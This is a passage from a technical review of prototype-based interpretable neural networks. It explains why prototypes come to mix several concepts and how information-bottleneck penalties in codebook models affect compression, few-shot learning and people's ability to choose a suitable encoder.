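A prototype's signature can also show that it probably mixes several concepts. Ley and colleagues trained small versions of PRISM on children's stories, with and without clustering terms adapted from Li and colleagues' R₁ and R₂. For a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most without these terms had the signature "tiger", "gorilla", "child", "cat", "dancer". With them, the top prototype's signature included "cake", "pastry" and "batter". The overall prediction loss was almost the same, at 1.2435 without clustering and 1.2513 with it, so a loss of specificity in the signatures can't be detected from the prediction loss. Ley and colleagues chose the cake sentence as an illustration, but their average measure of specificity also improved with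 clustering.

PRISM activates several prototypes at once, and counting how often each one is used doesn't show which are active together. Ley and colleagues therefore also record how strongly each pair of prototypes is active together. In a version with 4,096 prototypes and no clustering terms, the 5 percent of prototypes with the most shared activity accounted for 94.6 percent of it. Strong clustering reduced this to 65.1 percent. A prototype that takes part in nearly every prediction has a high usage count, but its presence explains little about any particular prediction.

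### Changing a prototype and measuring the result

The signature gives a prototype's direct contribution to one step of a prediction. To learn how the model's behaviour depends on the prototype, researchers have to change the prototype and run the model again.

Ley and colleagues did this for a group of 86 prototypes whose signatures favoured sexual content, which they found using keywords. They counteracted these prototypes while the model generated text. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, another language model's average rating for explicit content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, while its rating for quality hardly changed (1.010 before, 1.003 after). This shows that the group gives effective control over the output. It is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on the group, because the intervention subtracted five times each prototype's contribution. Subtracting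 it once would have cancelled an active prototype's contribution, and subtracting more than that makes the prototype suppress the words it normally supports.

In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) tested prototypes one at a time. Each layer of their language model has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The more similar a token is to the prototype, the more it writes into the channel. A second similarity score determines how much a later token reads from the channel.

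They chose which prototypes to target by their association with gender. Prototype 7 in layer 9 responded most strongly to sentences containing "women" and "girls", prototype 18 responded to words such as "man" and "boy", and prototype 2 had no clear link to gender and served as a control. These labels are approximate, as another language model examined the ten text sequences that most activated each prototype in the network and counted an average of 3.86 distinct themes per prototype.

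Yordanov and colleagues then overwrote each of the three prototypes with random numbers and measured how the probability of "women" changed at the point where the word occurs. They left out cases in which the word's initial probability was below 1 percent.

| Words before "women" | Original probability | "Female" prototype overwritten | "Male" prototype overwritten | Control overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
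| inequalities of | 3.21% | −17.80% | +11.50% | +0.74% |
| empowering | 4.24% | −3.00% | −0.13% | −0.17% |
| protect the rights of | 13.54% | +1.37% | +1.43% | +0.09% |
| equal opportunities for | 10.14% | −0.67% | −0.31% | −0.75% |
| climate change affects | 11.87% | +1.81% | +0.12% | +0.34% |

The changes are relative, so the largest drop takes the probability from 3.21 to about 2.64 percent. This drop occurs in the sentence Yordanov and colleagues chose because it activated the "female" prototype most strongly. In that sentence, the prototype has a causal role that the control lacks. The effects in the other four sentences are small and go in both directions. Yordanov and colleagues write that disrupting the "male" prototype consistently made female words more likely, but in this table the probability of "women" falls slightly in two of the five cases.

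The method of disruption also affects the result. In the first sentence, blocking what tokens write into the "female" channel lowered the probability of "women" by 16.60 percent, while blocking what they read from it raised the probability by 7.57 percent. These opposite signs are puzzling because Yordanov and colleagues describe either block as equivalent to removing the whole channel. Results were more uniform for a prototype associated with New Zealand. Overwriting it made "Zealand" less likely in all four test sentences, by between 1.11 and 20.67 percent.

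They also repeated one test in three models trained from different seeds. Each model had a prototype that responded most strongly to pandemic terms, in layer 1 of the first model, layer 7 of the second and layer 6 of the third. Overwriting that prototype changed the probability of "COVID" in a sentence about the World Health Organization by −1.60 percent, −0.41 percent and +12.62 percent, respectively. The prototype's causal role therefore varied between models even though its association with the pandemic recurred.

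## Why does one prototype come to stand for several concepts?

Mixed prototypes can result from the number of prototypes, the training labels, a rule that makes classes share prototypes, or the encoder that supplies the vectors.

### Too few prototypes

If a dataset contains more concepts than the model has prototypes, some concepts have to share a prototype. When the model is trained with squared error, some combinations of concepts produce much less error than others.

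Suppose two groups of encodings make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the data, and their centres are a distance d apart. If each group has its own prototype, the best position for it is the centre of the group. If they share a prototype, the best position is their joint mean, which lies w₂/(w₁ + w₂) × d from the first centre and w₁/(w₁ + w₂) × d from the second. Squaring these distances, multiplying each by its group's share and adding the results gives the extra error:

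cost of merging = w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂) × d²

*Analysis of Ward's Method* (Großwendt, Röglin and Schmidt, 2019) gives the same formula, using the number of points in each group instead of its share. It also shows that merging two groups increases the squared error by between nd²/2 and nd², where n is the number of points in the smaller group. Merging a small group therefore adds little error, however large the other group is.

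Take three concepts whose encodings are single numbers, centred at 0, 3 and 6. The first two each make up 49 percent of the data and the third makes up 2 percent. A model with only two prototypes has to merge one pair:

| Centres merged | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 (both common) | 0.49 × 0.49/0.98 × 9 | 2.205 |
| 3 and 6 (common and rare) | 0.49 × 0.02/0.51 × 9 | 0.173 |
| 0 and 6 (common and rare) | 0.49 × 0.02/0.51 × 36 | 0.692 |

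Merging the two common concepts adds almost 13 times as much to the loss as merging the rare concept with its neighbour, even though the two pairs are equally far apart. Merging the common concepts would add less only if the rare concept were more than 10.7 away from its neighbour.

The shared prototype ends up at 3.12, very close to the common concept's centre, and 96 percent of its inputs come from that concept. It would therefore be easy to mistake for a prototype that stands for that concept alone.

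The formula applies directly to R₂, the term in Li and colleagues' model that keeps every encoding close to a prototype. It is only a rough guide to a whole trained network, because training also moves the encodings and minimises other losses. A classification loss may counteract the merger if the rare concept has its own label, but if that loss is an ordinary average over the training images, the rare concept still accounts for only 2 percent of them. A penalty on the amount of information in the prototypes also favours merging.

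Designers can avoid this problem by adding prototypes, but they may not be able to judge from accuracy how many they need. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) presents ProtoPool, a classifier whose classes share a pool of prototypes. Its accuracy on 200 bird species stopped rising at around 200 prototypes. More prototypes might still have separated more concepts, but a designer looking only at accuracy would have no reason to add them. Elhadri and colleagues conclude from their survey that nobody yet knows how to determine the best number.

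Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, offer some evidence that models with fewer prototypes mix more. They took the ten bird patches that best match each prototype and measured part purity, here the share of patches that contain the same labelled body part:

| Model | Prototypes | Average part purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 44% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 43% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 35% |
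| ProtoTree | 202 | 13% |

Among the models compared, the number of prototypes correlates with purity, but only weakly, because the models also differ in other ways. ProtoPShare has a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and almost the same purity, while ProtoPool and ProtoTree have the same number of prototypes and very different purities.

### Labels that treat two concepts alike

More prototypes won't help if nothing in training leads the model to distinguish two concepts. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with clipart pictures of two children, which they relabelled as happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad if it contains neither.

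ProtoPNet and similar models are trained to match images of the same class to the same prototypes, so they could learn a single prototype that matches both a sun and a dog, where a person would expect one for each. Nauta and colleagues present this as a possibility, and they suspect that class-level training is the main reason prototypes fail to match human concepts.

The merging formula treats the distance d between two concepts as fixed, but training can change the encoder and shrink that distance. If the encoder gives suns and dogs the same vector, d is zero and one prototype can stand for both without penalty. The model can still classify every picture correctly, since both objects lead to the same label. Even if the happy class had ten prototypes, all ten could match both objects.

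A reconstruction loss would discourage one prototype from standing for several concepts, because a decoder can't correctly reconstruct a sun or a dog from a vector that doesn't distinguish them. Li and colleagues' model has such a loss, but ProtoPNet does not.

Real classes can also contain such alternatives. For example, males and females of one bird species may have quite different plumage, and species labels don't require the model to separate them.

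However, Nauta and colleagues' own measurements suggest that class labels can also make prototypes purer. They first trained their model, PIP-Net, without class labels, by making it assign altered copies of the same patch to the same prototype. When they then added the labels and kept the patch-matching loss, part purity rose from 61 to 92 percent with one encoder and from 29 to 63 percent with another. This may be because label-free training produces prototypes for background such as leaves, which match no annotated body part, and training with class labels then discards them. Whatever the reason, class labels don't always increase mixing, at least when another loss encourages similar patches to share a prototype.

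### Prototypes shared between classes

Sometimes designers deliberately connect one prototype to several classes. Many of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes are near-duplicates, because each species has its own set. For example, Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow each have a prototype for the eye. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) merges such prototypes after training to shorten the explanations.

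They couldn't rely on latent distance to find the duplicates, because ProtoPNet's training pushes prototypes of different classes apart even when they represent the same feature. Instead, they compared how two prototypes, p and q, respond to the training images:

similarity of p and q = 1 / Σ (score of p − score of q)²

The sum runs over all training images, and each score is the prototype's highest similarity to any patch of the image. Two prototypes are therefore similar if they score high on the same images and low on the same images. For each of the most similar pairs, ProtoPShare deletes one prototype, and the deleted prototype's class then uses the other.

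In one case, ProtoPShare merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into one, which Rymarczyk and colleagues describe as "a belly brighter than the wings". They also asked 57 people to compare a pair of prototypes chosen by this response-based measure with a pair chosen by latent distance. People found the response-based pair more consistent in 195 of 285 answers, preferred the other pair in 61, and were undecided in 29. This supports the new measure over latent distance, but the pair people found more consistent may still contain two concepts.

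The formula also ignores where in the image each score comes from. If a black cap and a white cheek always occurred on the same birds, their prototypes could have nearly identical scores and be merged.

Even so, this kind of merger doesn't make the surviving prototype respond to anything new. Its vector stays the same, and the best-performing version of ProtoPShare retrains only the read-out afterwards. More classes now use the prototype, so a class distribution would make it look more mixed, although it matches the same patches as before. This may be why ProtoPShare's part purity is so close to ProtoPNet's.

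ProtoPool's prototypes are more likely to stand for several concepts because classes share them during training. Each class has ten slots, and training gradually commits each slot to one prototype from the pool. If several classes choose the same prototype, they all influence its vector, which could settle between features that differ from class to class. Projection then replaces the vector with the nearest patch from any of those classes, so the picture shown for the prototype may come from one class even though many others use it.

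On photographs of cars, the average ProtoPool prototype served 2.73 car models, but some served more than thirty. Rymarczyk and colleagues show one that nine car models share and call it a "convex tailgate". Most of the nine are luxury cars, but one is a Fiat 500, which suggests that the prototype tracks a shape rather than a type of car.

Sharing prototypes didn't reduce accuracy on birds. With the same type of encoder, ProtoPool reached 80.3 percent accuracy with 202 prototypes, while ProtoPNet reached 79.5 percent with 1,655. Using fewer prototypes makes the explanation shorter, which is attractive if each shared prototype represents one feature, but accuracy doesn't measure whether it does.

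### Features that the encoder already mixes

A prototype can also inherit a mixture of concepts from the encoder. Each number in a network's internal vectors is the output of a neuron, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) attribute this to the limited number of neurons, which forces a network to encode several features in a single neuron.

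The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose latent vectors have two numbers, and red adds to the first while stripes add to the second. There is no third number for gloss, so the encoder represents a glossy patch as (0.7, 0.7). A patch that is moderately red and moderately striped also becomes (0.7, 0.7). A prototype at that point responds to both patches, and adding prototypes can't separate them because their encodings are identical. Such overlaps do little harm to the network's accuracy if the overlapping features rarely occur together.

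Some polysemantic units don't cause this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes superposition from the case where the vectors have enough dimensions for the features, but the features' directions don't line up with individual units. This misalignment doesn't affect a model that compares whole vectors by squared distance, because rotating the latent space would change what every unit responds to without changing any distance between vectors. PIP-Net is more vulnerable because each of its prototypes is a single unit, so a polysemantic unit is a mixed prototype.

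Polysemantic units are common, although estimates depend on which responses researchers examine. For *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), researchers inspected by hand only the strongest responses of 128 units in an image classifier. They judged that 69 percent of the units had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also covers weaker responses and reports that about 85 percent of units were polysemantic. If prototypes behave similarly, showing only the ten best-matching patches will miss much of the mixing.

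Class labels can't be the only cause, because the same problem occurs in networks trained without them, such as the large image model DINOv2. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows a unit in DINOv2's last layer that responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of image.

### A broader concept or a conflation?

A prototype that responds to both shirts and coats may be working as it should, because both are tops and share visible properties, such as sleeves and an opening for the neck. A conflation is a prototype that joins concepts with no such property in common, such as suns and dogs.

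A prototype that seems to stand for several concepts may stand for one broader concept that is hard to recognise at first. One unit in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* looked like a bullring detector, but closer analysis showed that it detected fields in general. There may also be no word for what a prototype's patches share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a concept can matter to a model's computation without having a natural human description. Patches that look unrelated are therefore only weak evidence that a prototype conflates several concepts.

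A better check is to look at what the prototype doesn't respond to. A prototype for tops should respond to pullovers, and to waistcoats even if the training data contained none. Dogs look more like cats than like suns, so a prototype that responds to dogs and suns but not to cats is unlikely to represent a single visual concept.

Another approach is to look for a gap between groups of patches. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) call a prototype inconsistent if its best-matching patches include at least two separate groups, each showing a distinct visual feature. Their algorithm searches for groups whose members all have similar encodings and ranks prototypes by how different the groups are. But training on class labels can lead the encoder to give suns and dogs the same vector. In that case, the algorithm will find no gap between them and will miss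 the conflation.

Bağcı and colleagues measure how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to a unit's strong responses by multiplying the earlier unit's output by its connection weight. They assume that different concepts rely on different earlier units. In their running example, image regions with dogs, violins and oceans form three clusters of contributions. Clustering the contributions could reveal a conflation that the final encodings don't show, but it could also split a legitimate broader concept. For example, a network might recognise shirts by their collars and coats by their length, though a person could reasonably group both as "tops".

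How specific a prototype should be depends on what the viewer wants to do, so none of these tests can settle it. A prototype for tops is good enough for separating clothes from shoes, but not for recommending something to wear in the snow. In the clipart task, even the two concepts in a "sun or dog" prototype share a property, because both make the children happy. A viewer who only needs the correct label can accept that prototype, but one who wants to predict the model's behaviour can't, because they couldn't tell from a picture of the sun that a dog would have the same effect.

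Measuring consistency also requires choosing how finely to divide concepts. Michalski and colleagues tested their method on computer-generated birds whose parts are all labelled. One prototype matched some patches that showed a leg alone and others that showed a leg with a red wing. Their measure counts these as two patterns, so it rates the prototype as inconsistent. A viewer could just as well say that the prototype represents a leg and that the patch sometimes includes the wing. The method in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) makes this choice explicit by letting the user set how finely to separate the concepts in a polysemantic unit.

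Michalski and colleagues also measured how much people agree. They recruited 54 people, 18 for each of three photo datasets (birds, cars and pets), and showed each group the ten prototypes from its dataset that their algorithm ranked as most inconsistent. Participants who considered a prototype inconsistent then sorted its patches into concept A, concept B or "something else".

| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Agreement between people on the concepts |
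|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 50% |

The first column doesn't show how common inconsistency is, because the algorithm had already selected the worst cases. The agreement figures show that people mostly saw the same two concepts in the bird and car prototypes, so those judgements were not merely personal taste. For pets, agreement was no better than if people had chosen at random between two equally common labels. Michalski and colleagues suggest that the pet prototypes contained more than two main concepts, which would leave each person to decide which to group together.

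## What happens to prototypes when a model must compress?

How specific a prototype should be depends on the task, so it would help if designers could adjust it. Peng and colleagues do this with a penalty. They first train a codebook model to recognise ten kinds of clothing. Then they gradually raise the penalty until the model can't tell the ten kinds apart at all, saving the encoder at many points. One training run produces a series of encoders, from very detailed to useless. Someone with a cruder task, such as sorting clothes into tops, shoes and everything else, can pick an encoder whose prototypes are about as coarse as the task and train a new read-out with a few labelled examples.

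Mixed prototypes can form in two ways as the model compresses. Several classes can come to share one prototype, or the encoder can assign inputs from every class to many prototypes at random. Both reduce complexity, which is the information that the chosen prototype carries about the input. Which one happens depends on the penalty.

### A model that draws its prototypes at random

Peng and colleagues call their model VQ-VIB-C. VQ-VIB stands for "vector-quantised variational information bottleneck", and C stands for "categorical". An information bottleneck is a training objective that balances how much information a representation keeps against how useful it is.

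The encoder turns an image into a vector of 32 numbers and measures its squared distance d² to each prototype in the codebook. It then draws one prototype at random, with probabilities that fall as the distance grows:

probability of prototype j = exp(−dⱼ²) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ²)

If there are only two prototypes, at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5, the model draws them with probabilities of about 60 and 40 percent. The entropy of this draw is 0.97 bits, almost that of a fair coin toss. If the second prototype moves to a squared distance of 5, the model draws the first one 99.3 percent of the time, and the entropy drops to 0.06 bits.

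Training adjusts a network using gradients, which can't be computed through the model's random draw. Training therefore uses a smooth approximation of the draw, known as the Gumbel-softmax trick, to calculate how to adjust the encoder.

In its simplest setting, with one prototype per input, the training loss is

loss = 10 × classification loss + 10 × reconstruction error + λ_H × H(Z|X) + clustering terms

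H(Z|X) is the entropy of the draw for a single input, averaged over inputs. The two clustering terms are the same as in the VQ-VAE. The weight λ_H is the setting that changes during training. For clothing, it starts at 0.001 and stays there until the model is about 90 percent accurate. From epoch 40 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it rises in steps of 0.2 until accuracy falls to 10 percent, which is chance level for ten classes.

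Peng and colleagues repeated this on two sets of photographs, CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) and iNaturalist (1,010 species), using smaller steps of 0.04 and 0.05. The speed matters because, in early experiments with the Gaussian variant described next, a faster rise tended to make the codebook collapse abruptly, leaving no useful encoders in between.

### The Gaussian variant

Peng and colleagues compare their model with an older design that they call VQ-VIB-N, where the N stands for "normal". Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, a paper on communicating agents. For each input, its encoder outputs the centre and spread of a Gaussian, draws a vector from that distribution, and replaces the vector with the nearest prototype.

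The randomness and the penalty both apply before the model chooses a prototype. The penalty measures how far the input's Gaussian diverges from a standard one, which is centred on zero with a spread of 1 in every direction. It is zero only when the encoder outputs the standard Gaussian for every input, and then the chosen prototype carries no information about the input. Tucker and colleagues show that the penalty is an upper bound on complexity, so reducing it enough forces the model to compress. But its formula does not include the codebook or the number of prototypes in use.

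Tucker and colleagues knew about this gap. Equally good systems at the same level of complexity can use different numbers of signals, and they wanted the one with the fewest. They therefore added a penalty on the entropy of the choice, with a small weight of 0.05. The exact entropy is hard to use in training because the model jumps to the nearest prototype, so they approximated it from the distances, using the same exponential formula that VQ-VIB-C later used for its draw.

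In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues set the weight of this extra term to zero. They therefore compare an entropy penalty with a Gaussian penalty alone, which is a little unfair to the original design. They tested the entropy term in VQ-VIB-N separately, and it improved results somewhat but did not consistently reduce the number of prototypes in use, probably because the model can only approximate the entropy.

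### Why the two penalties act in opposite directions

VQ-VIB-C can also take a complexity penalty in place of the entropy penalty, and Peng and colleagues tried this too. The penalty measures how far the draw for one input diverges from a uniform choice over all C prototypes in the codebook. The following derivation starts from their equations and is not an experimental result. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of the draw, and let H be its entropy. Then

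divergence = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ ÷ 1/C) = log C + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ = log C − H

The codebook size is fixed, so log C is constant. The only way to reduce the divergence is to increase H, which makes the choice of prototype more random. The entropy penalty reduces H, which makes the choice less random. For a model that uses one prototype per input, the two penalties are the same quantity with opposite signs.

Wu and Flierl (2018) had already split the divergence this way in *Variational Information Bottleneck on Vector Quantized Autoencoders*, and concluded that its entropy part encourages a model to spread inputs over more codebook vectors. *Generative Models* covers the limiting case of a VQ-VAE that always takes the nearest vector. The entropy is then zero and the divergence is always log C, so the divergence does not affect training.

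The algebra also shows what happens if a designer uses both penalties at once, with weights λ_H and λ_C. Their sum is

λ_H × H + λ_C × (log C − H) = (λ_H − λ_C) × H + a constant

For VQ-VIB-C with one prototype per input, only the difference between the weights λ_H and λ_C matters, so no combination of them could do anything that a single weight on the entropy can't. Peng and colleagues suggest that some combination might improve the models, but report that their first attempts, with λ_H fixed and λ_C rising, gave no obvious results.

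It may seem odd that a penalty on complexity can be the opposite of a penalty on entropy when both are supposed to compress. An invented example with four prototypes and four equally common classes helps here. All figures are in bits:

| Encoder | Entropy of the draw, H(Z\|X) | Divergence from uniform | Entropy of usage, H(Z) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate prototype for each class | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
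| One prototype for everything | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the four at random | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The second and third encoders both have zero complexity, since their choice of prototype doesn't depend on the input. But the divergence is zero only for the random one. The divergence equals the complexity plus log C − H(Z), and log C − H(Z) measures how unevenly the model uses its codebook. An encoder that assigns every input to one prototype uses the codebook as unevenly as possible, so it gets the maximum penalty despite having zero complexity. With a codebook of 1,000 vectors, that penalty is almost 10 bits.

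VQ-VIB-N's penalty is a divergence between Gaussians, so this identity does not apply to it directly. The penalty still has a similar effect. It widens narrow Gaussians and moves them towards a common centre, so they overlap and their samples land near many different prototypes.

### Why fewer prototypes remain

The entropy penalty is also zero for the first two encoders in the table. If an encoder always picks the same prototype for the same input, the penalty doesn't favour one prototype for everything over a separate prototype for each class. Lowering H(Z|X) without changing how often each prototype is used would raise complexity, because complexity is H(Z) − H(Z|X).

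A penalty on H(Z), the entropy of usage, would directly favour fewer prototypes. In *The deterministic information bottleneck*, Strouse and Schwab (2016) proposed penalising the entropy of the representation instead of the mutual information. They showed that the best encoder then assigns each input to a single cluster, whereas under the usual objective it assigns inputs partly at random. The loss used by Peng and colleagues contains the entropy of the draw for each input, although a reader could take the phrase "the entropy of the distribution over representations" in their abstract to mean the entropy of usage.

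The drop in the number of prototypes is therefore a consistent observation, but it does not follow from the derivation. On the clothing dataset, VQ-VIB-C gradually goes from many prototypes to one as the penalty rises. It also ends with one on CIFAR100, and on iNaturalist the number falls to two at the lowest complexity that Peng and colleagues illustrate.

A likely explanation is that crowded prototypes make the draw uncertain. If an encoding lies exactly on one of 1,000 prototypes and the other 999 are equally far away, they must be at a squared distance of about 11.5 for the model to draw the right one 99 percent of the time. Training can reduce this uncertainty by moving groups of encodings and their prototypes far apart, which keeps the distinctions between them, or by assigning the inputs of neighbouring prototypes to a single prototype. Moving two groups apart doesn't settle where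 an item between them belongs, such as a long shirt that resembles a short dress, but assigning both groups to one prototype removes the uncertainty at once. If this is right, classes with many in-between items should merge first. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction, but the clothing results fit it.

Other researchers use entropy to push usage in the opposite direction. *Vector Quantized-Aided XL-MIMO CSI Feedback with Channel Adaptive Transmission* (2026) describes a codebook model that compresses measurements of radio channels. Its loss rewards high entropy of usage, so that the model doesn't rely on a few vectors and leave others unused. In *Gaussian Mixture Vector Quantization with Aggregated Categorical Posterior* (2024), higher entropy on CIFAR-10 photographs went with more balanced use of the codebook and generally with lower reconstruction error, though not at every level.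 This agrees with the clothing experiment, where fewer prototypes came with higher reconstruction error. *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026) proposes a variant of the VQ-VIB objective that directly rewards information relevant to the task. These papers deal with different problems, so none of them replicates the results on clothing and photographs.

### What the compressed prototypes look like

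Peng and colleagues decoded the clothing models' 30 most used prototypes at several points in training and charted how often the models used each one for test images.

With VQ-VIB-C, the early charts have a long tail of rarely used prototypes, and some classes have more than one prototype, such as two for different types of handbag. As the penalty rises, the model mostly uses a few prototypes that each cover more. At low complexity, this produces the mixed prototype for dresses and four kinds of top.

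Peng and colleagues don't count dresses as tops when they test the encoders, but an example in the introduction to their user survey groups dresses with T-shirts, shirts and pullovers. The merged prototype therefore doesn't seem absurd. Still, because each class makes up a tenth of the dataset, an encoder that can't separate dresses from tops can be at most 90 percent accurate when sorting clothes into tops, shoes and other.

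With VQ-VIB-N, the number of prototypes in use hardly falls. Instead, the picture decoded from each prototype becomes blurrier, because the model might map any garment to any prototype. The best decoded picture is an average of the inputs that share the prototype, so all the pictures should be close to the average of the whole dataset.

At the end of training, VQ-VIB-C assigns every input the same prototype, so by the same reasoning, that prototype should also decode to a picture close to the average of all clothing. A viewer who saw only one decoded prototype from each model couldn't tell the models apart. Their usage charts differ clearly, with one bar for VQ-VIB-C and a long row for VQ-VIB-N.

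On iNaturalist, where each prototype is shown as its nearest training photograph, the model has many distinct prototypes at high complexity, for concepts such as birds or insects. At low complexity only two remain, and they correspond closely to animals and plants. This is striking because the training labels were individual species and the model never received the words "plant" or "animal". However, Peng and colleagues give no purity for the two prototypes, and they don't say what happened to the fungi, a third category in their test. The display is also hard to read, because one of the two photographs shows a bird in its nest and the caption has to point out the bird.

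For CIFAR100, the paper shows only charts of prototype usage from the beginning and end of compression. These confirm that VQ-VIB-C concentrates on fewer prototypes and VQ-VIB-N doesn't, but they can't show which objects came to share a prototype.

Compression doesn't always produce groups that make sense to people. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) reports an experiment that compressed the ten handwritten digits into fewer clusters. One solution had three clusters: the digit 1, the digit 7, and the other eight digits. The groups varied between solutions and weren't meaningful, because the objective depends only on class labels and ignores similarities between digits, such as 3 and 8. Any split into groups of eight, one and one therefore scores about the same.

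The reconstruction loss probably explains why the merged groups in the clothing model are more sensible. Peng and colleagues give it the same weight as the classification loss, and merging two classes that look alike adds less reconstruction error than merging a shirt with a boot. This also accounts for the dresses, which look more like long tops than like bags. Compression therefore groups things by how they look, or by how similar their features are in the ResNet18 network that first processes the photographs. The groups are useful for a task to the extent that the task depends on the same similarities.

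### Learning a new task from one example

To test whether compressed encoders are useful, Peng and colleagues froze each one and trained a new predictor for a cruder task, using 1 to 50 labelled examples per class. They trained five models of each kind and ran ten trials for each encoder. They also tested the β-VAE, an autoencoder with an adjustable complexity penalty. It has no codebook, so its latent vectors can take any value.

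With one labelled example per group, the best VQ-VIB-C encoder sorted clothes into tops, shoes and other with about 70 percent accuracy. The best VQ-VIB-N encoder reached 55 percent and the best β-VAE 40 percent. Four of the ten clothing classes are tops, so a program that always answered "top" would also score 40 percent. The best VQ-VIB-C encoder did better with its three labelled images than the β-VAE did with 150.

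VQ-VIB-C was most accurate at an intermediate level of compression. Peng and colleagues use reconstruction error as a stand-in for complexity, with a higher error meaning a less complex encoder. Accuracy rose as the error increased to about 0.055, then fell.

A rough calculation shows why some compression helps. Suppose an encoder has one prototype for tops and dresses, one for shoes, one for trousers and one for bags, and the three labelled examples are a shirt, a boot and a pair of trousers. The new predictor then has a label for three of the four prototypes. It classifies the tops, shoes and trousers correctly, which make up 80 percent of the items, but it gets the dresses wrong and has to guess about the bags. If the encoder had 40 prototypes, three examples would leave at least 37 of them unlabelled, and the predictor would have to rely on their positions. With only two prototypes, no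 predictor could separate three groups.

Separating living from non-living things on CIFAR100 gave a similar curve. With one example of each, VQ-VIB-C reached 70 percent accuracy, while the β-VAE barely exceeded the 50 percent expected by chance. When the task was to separate animals, plants and fungi on iNaturalist, VQ-VIB-C also improved at first as it became less complex.

On the 20-way grouping of CIFAR100, VQ-VIB-C still outperformed the other models, but its accuracy had no such peak and fell steadily as compression increased. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the 20 groups are less natural than living and non-living. Two of them, for example, are just different sorts of vehicle, and a model is unlikely to find that split on its own. Compression therefore reduces the number of labels a task needs only if the task's categories match the groups in which the prototypes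 merge.

The 20-way task also provides the clearest numbers on the two penalties:

| Model and penalty | Best accuracy on 20 groups, one example each |
|---|---|
| VQ-VIB-C, entropy penalty | about 38% |
| VQ-VIB-N, approximate entropy penalty | about 16% |
| VQ-VIB-C, complexity penalty | about 14% |

The first and last rows use the same architecture, so the penalty accounts for the difference between them. Peng and colleagues attribute the entropy penalty's advantage to the smaller number of prototypes. That can't be the whole explanation for this task, since accuracy was highest before much compression. Randomness in how the model draws prototypes may matter as much. Peng and colleagues pass each labelled image through the encoder only once, so its label attaches to whichever prototype the model draws. If the draw is nearly deterministic, similar images will get the same prototype and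 benefit from the label, but they probably won't if it is close to random.

Peng and colleagues also struggled to make VQ-VIB-N learn representations as detailed as those of the other two models, so some of its lower accuracy may come from training difficulties rather than from the way it compresses.

The advantage of compression shrinks as labels become plentiful. With 50 examples per class, the most complex encoders came close to the best results. In identifying all 1,010 species, VQ-VIB-C led with few examples, but the β-VAE overtook it with more because the β-VAE could represent differences between species that the codebook had lost. Models that join two or four prototypes into one message fell in between, reconstructing images better than models with one prototype but learning less from few examples.

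Accuracies from so few examples can also depend on details that have nothing to do with prototypes. In one check, Peng and colleagues trained a predictor on two positive examples and no negative ones. It should have answered "positive" every time, but in several cases it classified nearly everything correctly, including negative examples. The effect disappeared when they multiplied all encodings by 5 and added 1, so they did this in every experiment. They suspect that the predictor's random starting values happened to suit the encodings, but they do not establish the cause.

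### Can people pick the right encoder?

This helps only if someone can tell which encoder in the series suits the task. A program can choose by measuring each encoder's accuracy on labels set aside for testing, but this is unreliable when there are very few labels. On the clothing task, with two training examples per class and one set aside, automatic selection averaged 73 percent accuracy, while the best encoder exceeded 80 percent. Peng and colleagues therefore tested whether people could choose by looking at the prototypes.

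They recruited 80 people online and divided them into four groups of 20. Two groups saw decoded prototypes, one from VQ-VIB-C and the other from VQ-VIB-N. The other two saw a curve of reconstruction error during training for one of the models. Participants chose one of four encoders for each of three tasks: sorting clothes into tops, shoes and other; into the ten original classes; and into three arbitrary groups, one of which consisted of pullovers, dresses and sneakers. The four encoders were saved near the start of training, at the lowest reconstruction error, at an intermediate error and at the end.

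| Shown to participants | Tops, shoes, other | Ten classes | Arbitrary groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB-C prototypes | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| VQ-VIB-C error curve | 10% | 70% | 85% |
| VQ-VIB-N prototypes | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| VQ-VIB-N error curve | 10% | 80% | 85% |

The figures are the shares of people who chose the best encoder. In the last two tasks, the best encoder was the one with the lowest error, and most people found it whichever display they saw. Only the first task required a less complex encoder. In that task, 11 of the 20 people who saw VQ-VIB-C prototypes chose correctly, compared with 2 of 20 in each of the other groups. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, so the other displays seem to have misled people. Those who saw error curves often picked the encoder with the lowest error.

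The difference between 11 and 2 out of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01 by Fisher's exact test), but the size of the effect is much less certain. Peng and colleagues report a standard error of 6 percentage points for the 55 percent rate, whereas the usual formula for 11 out of 20 gives 11 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent.

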